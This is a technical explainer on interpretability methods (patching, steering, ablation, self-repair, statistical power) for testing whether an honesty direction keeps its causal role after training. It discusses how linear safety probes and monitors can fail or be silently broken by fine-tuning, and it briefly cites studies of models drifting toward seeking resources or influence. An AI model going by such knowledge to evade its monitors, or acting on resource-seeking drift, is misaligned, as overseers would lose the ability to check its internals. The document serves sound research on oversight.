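Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects reflect how a network arranges its representations, and that the small network can be understood as computing $x - x + x$. If $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_1 - h_2$, the output is $p - q + h_3$, and all three terms equal $x$ on normal inputs. Patching along $v$ replaces $p$ but leaves $q$ unchanged, so the two copies of $x$ that normally cancel no longer do.

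They also show that the connected-part check can reject a direction the network plainly uses. The connected part of $h_3$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching 5 into 1 along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. The same calculation gives 40% for the mixed direction, so the check wrongly ranks the mixed direction above $h_3$.

This result depends on the length of the connected part, which Makelov and colleagues' code rescales to 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues say that this rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it makes the patches along the connected parts of $h_3$ and $v$ each give the full 5. With a single output, the connected parts of all directions differ only in length, so the check can't distinguish the directions. The check is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

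Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the small network are partly arbitrary, since rotating its hidden layer makes $v$ the direction that carries the signal. They think GPT-2 is unlikely to contain cancelling copies, because strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence for their view, because a direction that works in a randomized layer can't reflect anything the layer learned.

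Wu and colleagues' objections to the measurements have some merit. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. A large percentage fall in log-odds can also reflect a tiny change in probability. For example, going from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds. But GPT-2 starts at odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds reduces them to about 6.5 to 1, which is a real shift even if the answer usually stays the same.

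A second experiment, on factual recall, is weaker evidence because it trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and each direction may only have learned to force one answer. The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds that the problem seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

The disagreement matters less for a rewarded direction than for a general theory of how networks work. Patching along $v$ may activate an idle pathway or separate two cancelling copies, but neither the pathway nor the pair of copies contributes to the output on normal inputs. Here, a direction has a causal role to the extent that behavior depends on it in normal operation, so patching overstates that role on both accounts.

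### When a direction has more effect than the whole activation

Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation that contains it, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a study of learned interventions, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which describes how the log-odds respond to a small change in each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

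$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of patching along each direction in a complete perpendicular set add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions' combined effect has the opposite sign.

For example, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21. If $w = (0, 1)$ instead, the whole patch has no effect because the output doesn't respond to the coordinate that changes. Patching along the new halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is a two-dimensional version of Makelov and colleagues' false positive.

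Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the last layer's output for the final token, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching the input. With its usual cross-entropy loss, DAS found directions whose effect was larger than that of switching the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect per model was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large. They then trained from the same starting directions with a loss that penalizes any difference from the effect of switching the input, and the median difference was 3%. The excess therefore comes mainly from cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows.

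Earlier in the network, DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small models. In one example, with a movie review as input to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as switching the input did, while patching only the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58% of DAS's total advantage over whole-activation patching across all these locations, but kept 90% of the whole-activation effect. The learned directions therefore work partly by changing the model's attention patterns.

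Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location. Because a location may matter only in combination with another, they also measure what it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence. They choose the more favorable arrangement on training data and measure it on test data. If the whole activation has a clear effect, they recommend reporting the learned effect as a multiple of it. If only the learned direction has a clear effect, they recommend reporting it as "off-route", together with the largest whole-activation effect consistent with the data. The six models had 4,300 off-route locations, but the median learned effect there was only 4% of the effect of switching the input.

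For a rewarded direction, the main risk comes from refitting. Researchers usually derive the original direction from labels, without looking for a large effect. Under simple conditions, the difference between averages should in theory have the same effect as the whole activation. But testing whether a trained model still uses the concept involves fitting a new direction, and DAS would find a working direction almost anywhere, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the concept had only moved. It is safer to refit with the method that produced the original direction and compare the result with a whole-activation patch.

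This comparison can only identify a problem when patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, so it would not catch the mixed direction in the three-unit network. Patching all three units also changes that network's output from 1 to 5, because $h_3$ carries the signal. The tested direction may therefore not be responsible for an effect even when the effect is no larger than the whole activation's.

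### Pushes far outside the natural range

Steering can also mislead because the experimenter chooses the size of the push, and a large enough push makes a nearly useless connection look important. Suppose training has cut the weight on the honesty readout from 1 to 0.02. Moving the readout from $-1$ to $+1$ then raises the log-odds of an honest answer by 0.04, which raises the honesty rate by about one percentage point. A push 77 times as large raises the log-odds by about 3.1, enough to take the honesty rate from 27% to 89%.

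A threshold can also make steering work along a direction that has no effect in its natural range. Suppose a later unit responds only when the readout exceeds 5. Ordinary honest answers, whose readouts average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, almost never activate it, but steering that adds 20 to the readout always will. This is another kind of dormant pathway, one that lies along the tested direction itself.

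The factor of 77 comes from the word tasks of Shih and colleagues, where steering vectors worked only at many times the natural size. The researchers also tested other vectors of the same length, with effects expressed as a share of what patching the correct activations at every remaining layer achieved:

| Added vector | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
| Natural difference for the same prompt | 61% | −10% |
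| Average natural difference from other prompts | 61% | 9% |
| Steering vector for a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, but in Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well. If the researchers had used only a random direction as a control, Qwen's vector would have looked specific to its task too, at 54% against 18% for the random direction. A test of a rewarded direction should therefore include directions for other concepts, scaled to the same length.

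Even Llama's specific effect didn't behave like a signal for "the correct answer". Shih and colleagues gave the models two arbitrary answer labels and swapped which one was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the swap on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, but the effect of steering didn't follow it. In Qwen, steering shifted the log-odds by 1.09 toward one fixed label, whichever label was correct, and by 0.32 away from the correct one. In Llama, it shifted them by 0.23 toward a fixed label and 0.25 away from the correct one. The same test would suit an honesty direction. If raising it favors the word "True" even when "True" is the lie, the direction is promoting that word rather than honesty.

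In another experiment, the researchers added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 18 to 25. They found no sign that the early layers turned the vector into a lasting task representation. The effect seems to depend on the vector staying in the residual stream until the late layers, though the experiment doesn't show what those layers do with it.

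The clearest comparison comes from their state-tracking model, in which editing a 16-dimensional subspace produced the intended next state in 80% of cases. A steering vector built by the usual method succeeded in 64% of cases, although only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in that subspace. Success rates alone therefore don't show whether two interventions edit the same subspace. The steering vector could still have affected the subspace indirectly through later layers, so the comparison rules out only a direct edit.

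### Adding ablation to detection and steering

*A necessity check for linear safety probes* (April 2026), a forum post describing one researcher's experiments, argues that detecting and steering a behavior don't establish that a model uses a direction. It calls for ablation as a third test. The post reports that steering changed the behavior steadily in every case tested, but ablation often failed:

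| Model and behavior | Ablating the difference between averages | Ablating a logistic-regression probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Four of the eight entries contain at least one failure, and neither way of finding a direction is reliably better. This supports running an ablation as well as steering. But a failure doesn't always mean the model ignores the direction, because ablation can miss a real causal role.

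Some of the post's numbers are inconsistent. It describes four model families, but the table covers three. It reports a detection AUROC of at least 0.91, but the table lists 0.49, which is chance level, for the difference between averages in Mistral. Because that direction also failed at detection, it is weak evidence about accurate probes with no causal role. The post gives no sample sizes and mentions no control directions for the ablations.

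The post attributes the failures to confounds, which are features such as formality that correlate with the behavior. It suggests that when a confound dominates the difference between averages, ablation removes the confound and leaves most of the causal signal. The arithmetic supports this only in part. Suppose refused and answered requests differ by 1 along the axis that controls refusal and by 3 along formality. Ablating the direction $(1, 3)$ makes the two groups' averages equal on both axes. But on test requests of average formality, the same ablation removes only a tenth of the refusal signal. The explanation therefore works if the confound is present in the data used to fit the direction and absent from the test data.

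To find a better direction, the post removes the axis of greatest variation within the groups, refits the difference between averages, and measures its cosine with the original. In Gemma the cosine was 0.54, and ablating the refitted direction lowered refusal by 17 points. The proposed procedure keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and otherwise uses the refitted one. It accepts the chosen direction only if ablating it produces a change of the expected sign, as shown by the confidence interval.

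The post reports that this procedure found all 17 working directions in 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other 5. This result is weaker evidence than a perfect score would usually be, because the last step is the ablation itself, which builds in much of the agreement, and the 0.80 threshold was chosen on the same cases. The post presents the threshold as a proof of concept and expresses the least confidence about applying it to other behaviors.

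The post offers only limited evidence about training. It reports that a companion experiment, *Fine-Tuning Silently Breaks Linear Safety Monitors*, found the same separation between detection, steering and ablation under fine-tuning, but gives no figures. It also quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Neither finding concerns a rewarded direction.

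The post goes too far in calling ablation the only one of the three tests that proves a causal role. In the three-unit network, ablating the mixed direction changed the output although neither part of it carried the signal. But ablation and patching do test the effect of differences that occur between real inputs, which steering at an arbitrary strength does not. Steering shows that a direction can move behavior, but testing whether it normally does requires ablation and patches within the natural range, with a check that the edit isn't working through a dormant part. If steering still works after training, but ablation and natural-sized patches have clearly lost the effects they had before, the most likely explanation is that the direction has lost its causal role and steering works through a pathway that normal inputs don't activate.

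## Why a test can miss a causal role, and how large a loss it can detect

Ablations and natural-sized patches can also show little or no effect even when the model relies on the direction. Other parts of the network may compensate for the edit, or the edit may act in the wrong place or on prompts where the behavior is already at its floor or ceiling. Even a well-designed intervention needs enough data, and detecting that an effect has halved takes far more data than detecting that it exists.

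### Components that compensate for an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often changed its output to compensate. Researchers now call this self-repair. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could have trained the network to work without them.

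The best-documented case is the task with Mary and John, where three attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals.

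Someone who ablated only the three heads would conclude that they hardly matter. That would be a mistake if the purpose were monitoring, because the heads do help write the answer on normal inputs, so it is sensible to monitor them. But removing them would not stop the behavior. The same would be true of an honesty direction with a backup.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word (its raw score before conversion to a probability), but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the missing 0.3 is self-repair. It appeared in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually partial, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Some self-repair comes from simple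 arithmetic.

They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalization. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the activation by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablation usually shortens the activation, so the division scales up everything that remains. If $S'$ is the number after ablation and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

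Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and ablating the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

For a single direction, the size of this problem depends on the kind of ablation. If an activation has length 100 and a raw projection of 31 onto the honesty direction, zero ablation shortens it by about 5%, whereas setting the projection to its mean of 30 shortens it by 0.3%. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization fixed during the edit.

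### Counterweights and dormant backups

Self-repair can also occur when a later component partly cancels what an earlier one writes. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this mechanism accounts for self-repair in general. They had four instruction-tuned models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The responses were close to straight lines, without the threshold expected from a component that switches on only when the signal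 disappears. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those worked against the neurons being moved. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

This is good evidence that these "counterweights" already oppose the core neurons in the unedited model, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The 81 directions came from a search for output weights related to truth and falsity, and in GPT-2 Small, three of the ten heads that the intervention could reach didn't fit the pattern. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally work against the right name, but other heads had no large negative effect before the ablation and began to contribute only after it.

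With a linear counterweight, ablation correctly measures how much behavior depends on the direction overall, but it can't show why that dependence has changed. Suppose the honesty direction adds 1.0 to the log-odds of an honest answer and a counterweight subtracts 0.7. If training strengthens the counterweight to 1.0, ablation has no effect, just as if the later layers had stopped reading the direction. Researchers can distinguish these cases by ablating the direction while holding the counterweight's output at its normal value. Ablation then lowers the log-odds by 1.0 if the later layers still read the direction, and has no effect if they don't.

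Dormant backups are harder to find, because in the intact model a perfectly dormant backup looks exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set $\mathcal{S}$, and compute

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\text{ present})$$

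where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating the candidate changes the model's output. A backup has a high score because it becomes important only when the primary set is missing. In the name task, this score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore finds backups for the particular components removed, rather than heads that respond to any damage.

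Researchers could ablate a rewarded direction $v$ and then look for heads or other directions whose ablation does more harm than it did with $v$ intact. If they find such a head or direction in the trained model but not in the original, training has probably added a backup.

Some mechanisms have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things in four models, searched the rest of each network again, and found almost nothing that could take over. The paper acknowledges that this search could have missed a mechanism spread across many components.

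Patching in both directions is a check that takes less work. Suppose a model answers honestly if either of two copies of a signal indicates honesty. Patching a dishonest value into one copy on an honest prompt has no effect, because the other copy is enough. Patching an honest value into one copy on a dishonest prompt flips the answer. If both copies must indicate honesty, the results are reversed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls these OR-like and AND-like circuits. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will miss one of the two.

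### Ablations with uneven doses

Ablations can also give weak or confusing results because they move different prompts by very different amounts. Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation on a common scale. For two matching prompts, let $m$ be the average of the two projections and $\Delta$ the partner's projection minus the prompt's own. Setting the projection to $u$ corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-u)}{\Delta}$$

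At $\lambda = 1$ the prompt keeps its normal value, at $-1$ it has its partner's value, and at 0 it has neither prompt's signal.

In the earlier example with projections of 31 and 29, zero ablation gives $\lambda = -30$ for the honest prompt and $+30$ for the dishonest one, so both look far more dishonest than the dishonest prompt originally did. Mean ablation sets both projections to 30, which gives the intended $\lambda = 0$. But for a pair at 30.6 and 30.4, mean ablation still sets both projections to 30, which gives $\lambda = -5$ and $+5$. This removes the difference within the pair but also pushes both prompts toward dishonesty. When matched pairs are available, setting each prompt's projection to its own pair's midpoint avoids this shift.

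### The wrong direction, layer or position

A vector fitted to an earlier checkpoint can also miss a representation that has rotated during training, so comparing checkpoints requires refitting the direction. Even with the correct vector, an edit can fail at some layers because the next layer may undo it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, a layer's contribution tended to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about $-0.2$. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and appeared during pretraining.

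Using interventions, Patrawala and colleagues showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. It cancels that contribution almost completely in some directions and reinforces it in a smaller set. If the rewarded direction is one of those cancelled, an edit at layer 20 may be mostly gone after layer 21, even though the same edit at another layer would change the answer. They did not test concept directions in particular, so it is unknown how often edits to those directions are cancelled. Researchers can check by measuring the projection onto the direction a few layers after the edit. If the edit has disappeared by then, a null result is weak evidence about how the model uses the concept elsewhere.

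The best position for adding a direction can also be surprising. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva add a direction for "green" at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They estimate that a small push at the earlier word "green" raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as one at the last token, where the model is about to name the color. The last token generally has more influence on the output, but this direction is poorly suited to promoting "green" there.

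### Prompts on which the behavior cannot move

The box example comes from a formula that splits the effect of a small push into three factors. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $r_c$ contain a 1 for every token that expresses the concept $c$ and a 0 for every other token. The total probability of the concept is then $r_c \cdot p$. Let $J_h v$ be the list of rates at which the logits change as the activation $h$ moves along $v$. A token's probability rises if its logit grows faster than the average logit, weighted by $p$. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which equals two standard deviations times a correlation:

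$$\frac{d\,(r_c \cdot p)}{d\alpha} = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r_c, J_h v) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the relative logits of plausible tokens, whether or not they belong to the concept. Responsiveness is how much room the concept's probability has to change. It is highest when the concept's tokens have a total probability of one half and falls to zero as that total approaches 0 or 1. Alignment is how much the logit changes favor the concept's tokens over others, and it is negative when they favor the others.

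Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text in four models, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the direction suppress its own concept. These comparisons are between extremes, so typical prompts will differ less. Still, the same direction in the same model can have a strong effect on one set of prompts and almost none on another.

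Alignment also varies a lot with context. In most of the models, the directions that would best promote a given concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. The best direction for one context kept only 10 to 40% of its alignment in another, and even less in early layers. A null result on trivia questions therefore doesn't rule out a role for an honesty direction when the model reports on its own work.

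When only two answers are possible, the formula also shows how much a change in the honesty rate alone can distort a comparison of checkpoints. Let $P$ be the probability of an honest answer, and suppose the push raises the log-odds of honesty by $d$. Capacity is then $d\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, and alignment is 1. Their product is

$$d\,P(1-P)$$

For $d = 0.5$, this predicts an increase of 12.5 percentage points at $P = 0.50$ and 1.0 point at $P = 0.98$. The exact increases are 12.2 and 0.8 points. The increase in percentage points is therefore more than 90% smaller when honesty is at 98% than when it is at 50%.

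*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports the assumption behind this calculation. It found that the log-odds of the behavior rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, so the probability of the behavior followed an S-shaped curve and barely changed near its maximum.

### Log-odds alongside rates

Researchers should therefore report log-odds as well as rates. In an extreme example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in its logit, but the probability changes by less than one percentage point. The logarithm of the probability also hides the change, because it can't rise above zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, which does not saturate. The choice of measure can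 also change which tokens seem important. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Rates still matter, because a large shift in log-odds may never change an answer. But generated text can hide an effect completely. When a model always picks its most likely token, an intervention that shifts the probabilities without changing which token is most likely leaves the text identical. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that unchanged text is therefore not evidence of no effect.

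Log-odds correct the comparison between checkpoints, but a change is still harder to detect on prompts where the model is almost always honest. Detecting a rise of 0.5 in log-odds takes about 250 sampled answers per condition when the model is honest half the time, and about 4,100 when it is honest 98% of the time, according to the formula in the next subsection. This is another reason to choose prompts on which both checkpoints sometimes lie.

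Step-by-step reasoning, like a high rate, can make a loss hard to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether the model would seek resources or influence it didn't need. The share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone when reasoning was on, and 30 points lower when it was off.

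Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since the comparison model gave acceptable answers about 97% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. But the drop without reasoning is about 1.5 in log-odds, and the same shift from 97% would have lowered the rate by about 11 points, which the test could easily have detected. Reasoning must therefore have prevented most of the change from appearing in the answers. A causal test run only with reasoning on could miss a direction's effect in the same way, so it makes sense to test with reasoning both on and off.

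### How many answers a test needs

Suppose researchers collect $n$ independent answers while intervening on the rewarded direction and $n$ under a control intervention, then compare the share $p$ of honest answers in each condition. The squared standard error of the difference, $\mathrm{SE}^2$, is the sum of $p(1-p)/n$ over the two conditions, as in the Countdown test.

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is $\delta$, 80% of estimates will be above $\delta - 0.84\,\mathrm{SE}$. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, this point has to lie at the threshold, so $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\mathrm{SE} = 2.8\,\mathrm{SE}$. Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

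$$n = \frac{7.84\,\sum p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where the sum runs over all the conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version.

Near $p = 0.5$, each condition contributes 0.25 to the sum. Detecting a 20-point effect therefore takes $7.84 \times 0.5 / 0.2^2 = 98$ answers per condition.

Testing whether training has halved that effect takes four conditions, the rewarded and control directions at both checkpoints. The sum is now 1.0, and the change to detect is 10 points, so $n = 7.84 \times 1.0 / 0.1^2 = 784$ answers per condition. This is 8 times as many as before, because halving the difference to detect multiplies $n$ by 4 and the noise from two more conditions doubles it. With twice as many conditions, the experiment needs 16 times as many answers in total, 3,136 instead of 196.

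Researchers can estimate how large a loss an experiment can detect before running its second half. If the effect at each checkpoint has a standard error of $s$, the change between two checkpoints has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The smallest change detectable with 80% power is then $2.8 \times \sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $4s$. The effect before training therefore has to be about 4 standard errors from zero for the experiment to reliably detect a complete loss, and about 8 to detect a loss of half.

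Few published effects are that clear. In the capitulation study by Aamir and Bin Adil, ablation lowered the flip rate by 4.8 points, or 2.7 times the standard error of about 1.8 points. Repeating the test with the same precision after training that model would detect even a complete loss of the effect less than half the time. Yeung and Ramaswamy's comparison of checkpoints had a standard error of 9.2 points, so it could reliably detect only changes of about 26 points or more.

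### Pairing prompts and reading probabilities

Pairing the answers by prompt, as suggested for the Countdown test, reduces the number of prompts required. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two conditions, and all conditions have the same variance, pairing multiplies that number by $1 - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, it falls from 98 to 49 and from 784 to 392. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it adds precision without requiring more data.

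Random sampling of the model's answers limits the correlation. Suppose the probability of an honest answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, as in one of Miller's examples. Even if an intervention changes nothing, single answers to the same prompt with and without it then have a correlation of only one third, which reduces the number of prompts needed from 784 to about 520.

Researchers can avoid this sampling noise by recording the probability of the honest answer instead of sampling an answer. In the same example, this cuts the variance per condition from 1/4 to 1/12. Testing for a halving then takes about 130 prompts if the probabilities are correlated at 0.5 between conditions, and 26 if they are correlated at 0.9. Recording probabilities works best when the answer is a single token such as "True" or "False". For longer answers, researchers can sample several per prompt and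 average them. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being measured.

Rewording the same question gives less new information than writing a new one. Kaplan used six wordings of each of 30 questions but computed intervals by resampling the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings. Ignoring such groups can make results look more precise than they are. In one reading benchmark that Miller examined, accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, and bringing it back down would have taken nine times as much data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, handles grouped questions and can estimate power by simulation when two conditions share prompts. Researchers who look at results while an experiment is still running also need intervals that allow for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*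 (Asiaee, 2026) provides them for patching and ablation effects.

### What a null result can rule out

An effect can exist even when a test finds no significant result. *Lagged Coupling* describes steering as "null-equivalent" in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, because the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. But if the true effect were exactly two standard deviations, about half of all measurements would fall inside that range. The basic push also had the same length at every checkpoint, while typical projections grew up to 57-fold, so the push became smaller relative to them as training went on. The paper also reports flat curves at greater strengths and records the noise level of every test, which makes its null results more informative than most, but interpreting them still requires an upper limit on the effect that could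 remain.

Kaplan reports such a limit, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. To show that a direction has lost nearly all of its role, researchers should decide in advance how large a remaining effect they will accept. Suppose they want to show that a 20-point effect has fallen to less than 5 points in either direction. Even if the true remaining effect is zero, they need about 1,700 unpaired answers per condition near $p = 0.5$ to have an 80% chance of showing this. That is more than twice as many as they would need to detect that the effect has halved.

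### Calibrating the test with known losses

The formulas assume that all errors are random and of a known size. Researchers can check whether a test detects losses at the expected rate by running it on models where they know how much of the causal role is missing.

A simple way to create such models needs no training. Let $r$ be the projection before the tester's edit and $r'$ the projection after it, and pass the later layers

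$$(1-f)\,r' + f\,r$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the causal role removed. Without an edit, $r' = r$, so the answers and the readout are the same for every $f$. With an edit, only a fraction $1-f$ of it gets through. This imitates the two-coordinate example, in which later layers move part of their weight to a copy that the tester doesn't touch.

One researcher chooses $f$ for each run, including some runs with $f = 0$, and another carries out the whole test without knowing the value. Plotting the share of runs in which the tester reports a loss against $f$ gives a detection curve. For a direction with a 20-point effect, unpaired answers near $p = 0.5$, and effects proportional to $1-f$, the formulas predict:

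| Fraction of the role removed | Detection with 98 answers per condition | Detection with 784 answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 8% | 29% |
| 50% | 17% | 80% |
| 75% | 32% | 99% |
| 100% | 51% | Over 99% |

The left column shows that a sample large enough to find the original effect may be too small to detect its loss. A test with an 80% chance of finding the original effect has only a 51% chance of detecting its complete disappearance.

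If the measured curve is lower than predicted, the answers are probably noisier than the formula assumes, perhaps because of grouped prompts or inconsistent grading. If the tester reports losses much more than 5% of the time at $f = 0$, the test produces too many false alarms. Measuring a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 points takes around 60 blind runs, so this check is practical mainly for tests that are easy to repeat.

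Kaplan provides a good model for the procedure. In a null test, 40 versions of the models answered the same questions about self-interest twice. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases, as many as expected by chance. Kaplan then trained models on data with increasing shares of harmful advice to see when the change became detectable, and repeated some of the training runs with different random seeds. This method controls the share of harmful advice in the training data, but the true size of the resulting change is unknown. To calibrate a test for a causal role, researchers have to set the size of the loss itself.

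Scaling down the edit doesn't reproduce a rotated direction, a new counterweight or a backup. Testing for those requires networks whose internal workings are known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most carry out short programs, and one does the name task. Its training method swaps internal values in both the network and the program it is meant to follow, and trains the network to give the same output as the program. It also trains the parts of the network outside the circuit not to affect the answer.

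Researchers could use these models to check whether a test distinguishes parts that matter from parts that don't. To get a series with, say, 25%, 50% and 75% of a role removed, they would have to build it themselves. One way is to add a second copy of a variable and train the network to respond by a chosen amount when the first copy is swapped. A test's performance on small networks may not carry over to large language models, but if it misses a known loss in a small network, there is little reason to trust it in a large one.

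### Matching results to explanations

The next table applies when the direction had a clear effect before training and the test has enough power. The intervention columns show effects after training relative to those before. A "refitted direction" is one fitted to the trained model in the same way as the original.

| Readout | Ablation | Patching | Steering | Refitted direction | Possible explanations |
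|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Much the same as the old one | The direction has kept its role |
| Accurate | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Strong effect | The encoding has rotated, or later layers now rely on another copy |
| Accurate | Weaker in points, unchanged in log-odds | The same | The same | The same | The behavior is close to its floor or ceiling |
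| Accurate | None | Works only when adding honesty | Works | No effect when ablated | Another copy or a backup is enough by itself |
| Accurate | None | None | Works only at large doses | No effect | The role is lost and steering uses a dormant pathway, or a counterweight cancels small changes |
| Accurate | None | None | None | No effect | The role is lost, has moved to another layer or position, or appears only on other prompts |
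| Near chance | None | None | None | Accurate, with a strong effect | The encoding has moved to a very different direction |
| Near chance | None | None | None | Near chance | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

Further tests can distinguish between some of these explanations. For the second row, researchers can fit a direction to each checkpoint and compare the two. If the directions are nearly the same, the later layers have changed what they read. If they differ, the encoding has rotated. Ablating a second component together with $v$ can reveal a backup, and holding later components at their normal output can reveal a counterweight.

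A finite set of tests cannot separate some other explanations. A direction that has lost its role gives the same results as one that matters only on untried prompts, and a search for backups covers only the candidates tested. *Position* (2026), which argues for stating the assumptions behind causal claims about model internals, notes that an ablation can also have no effect because the representation is spread across many components. For these reasons, Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test shows only that a causal role is "not established" for the site, strength and outcome tested.

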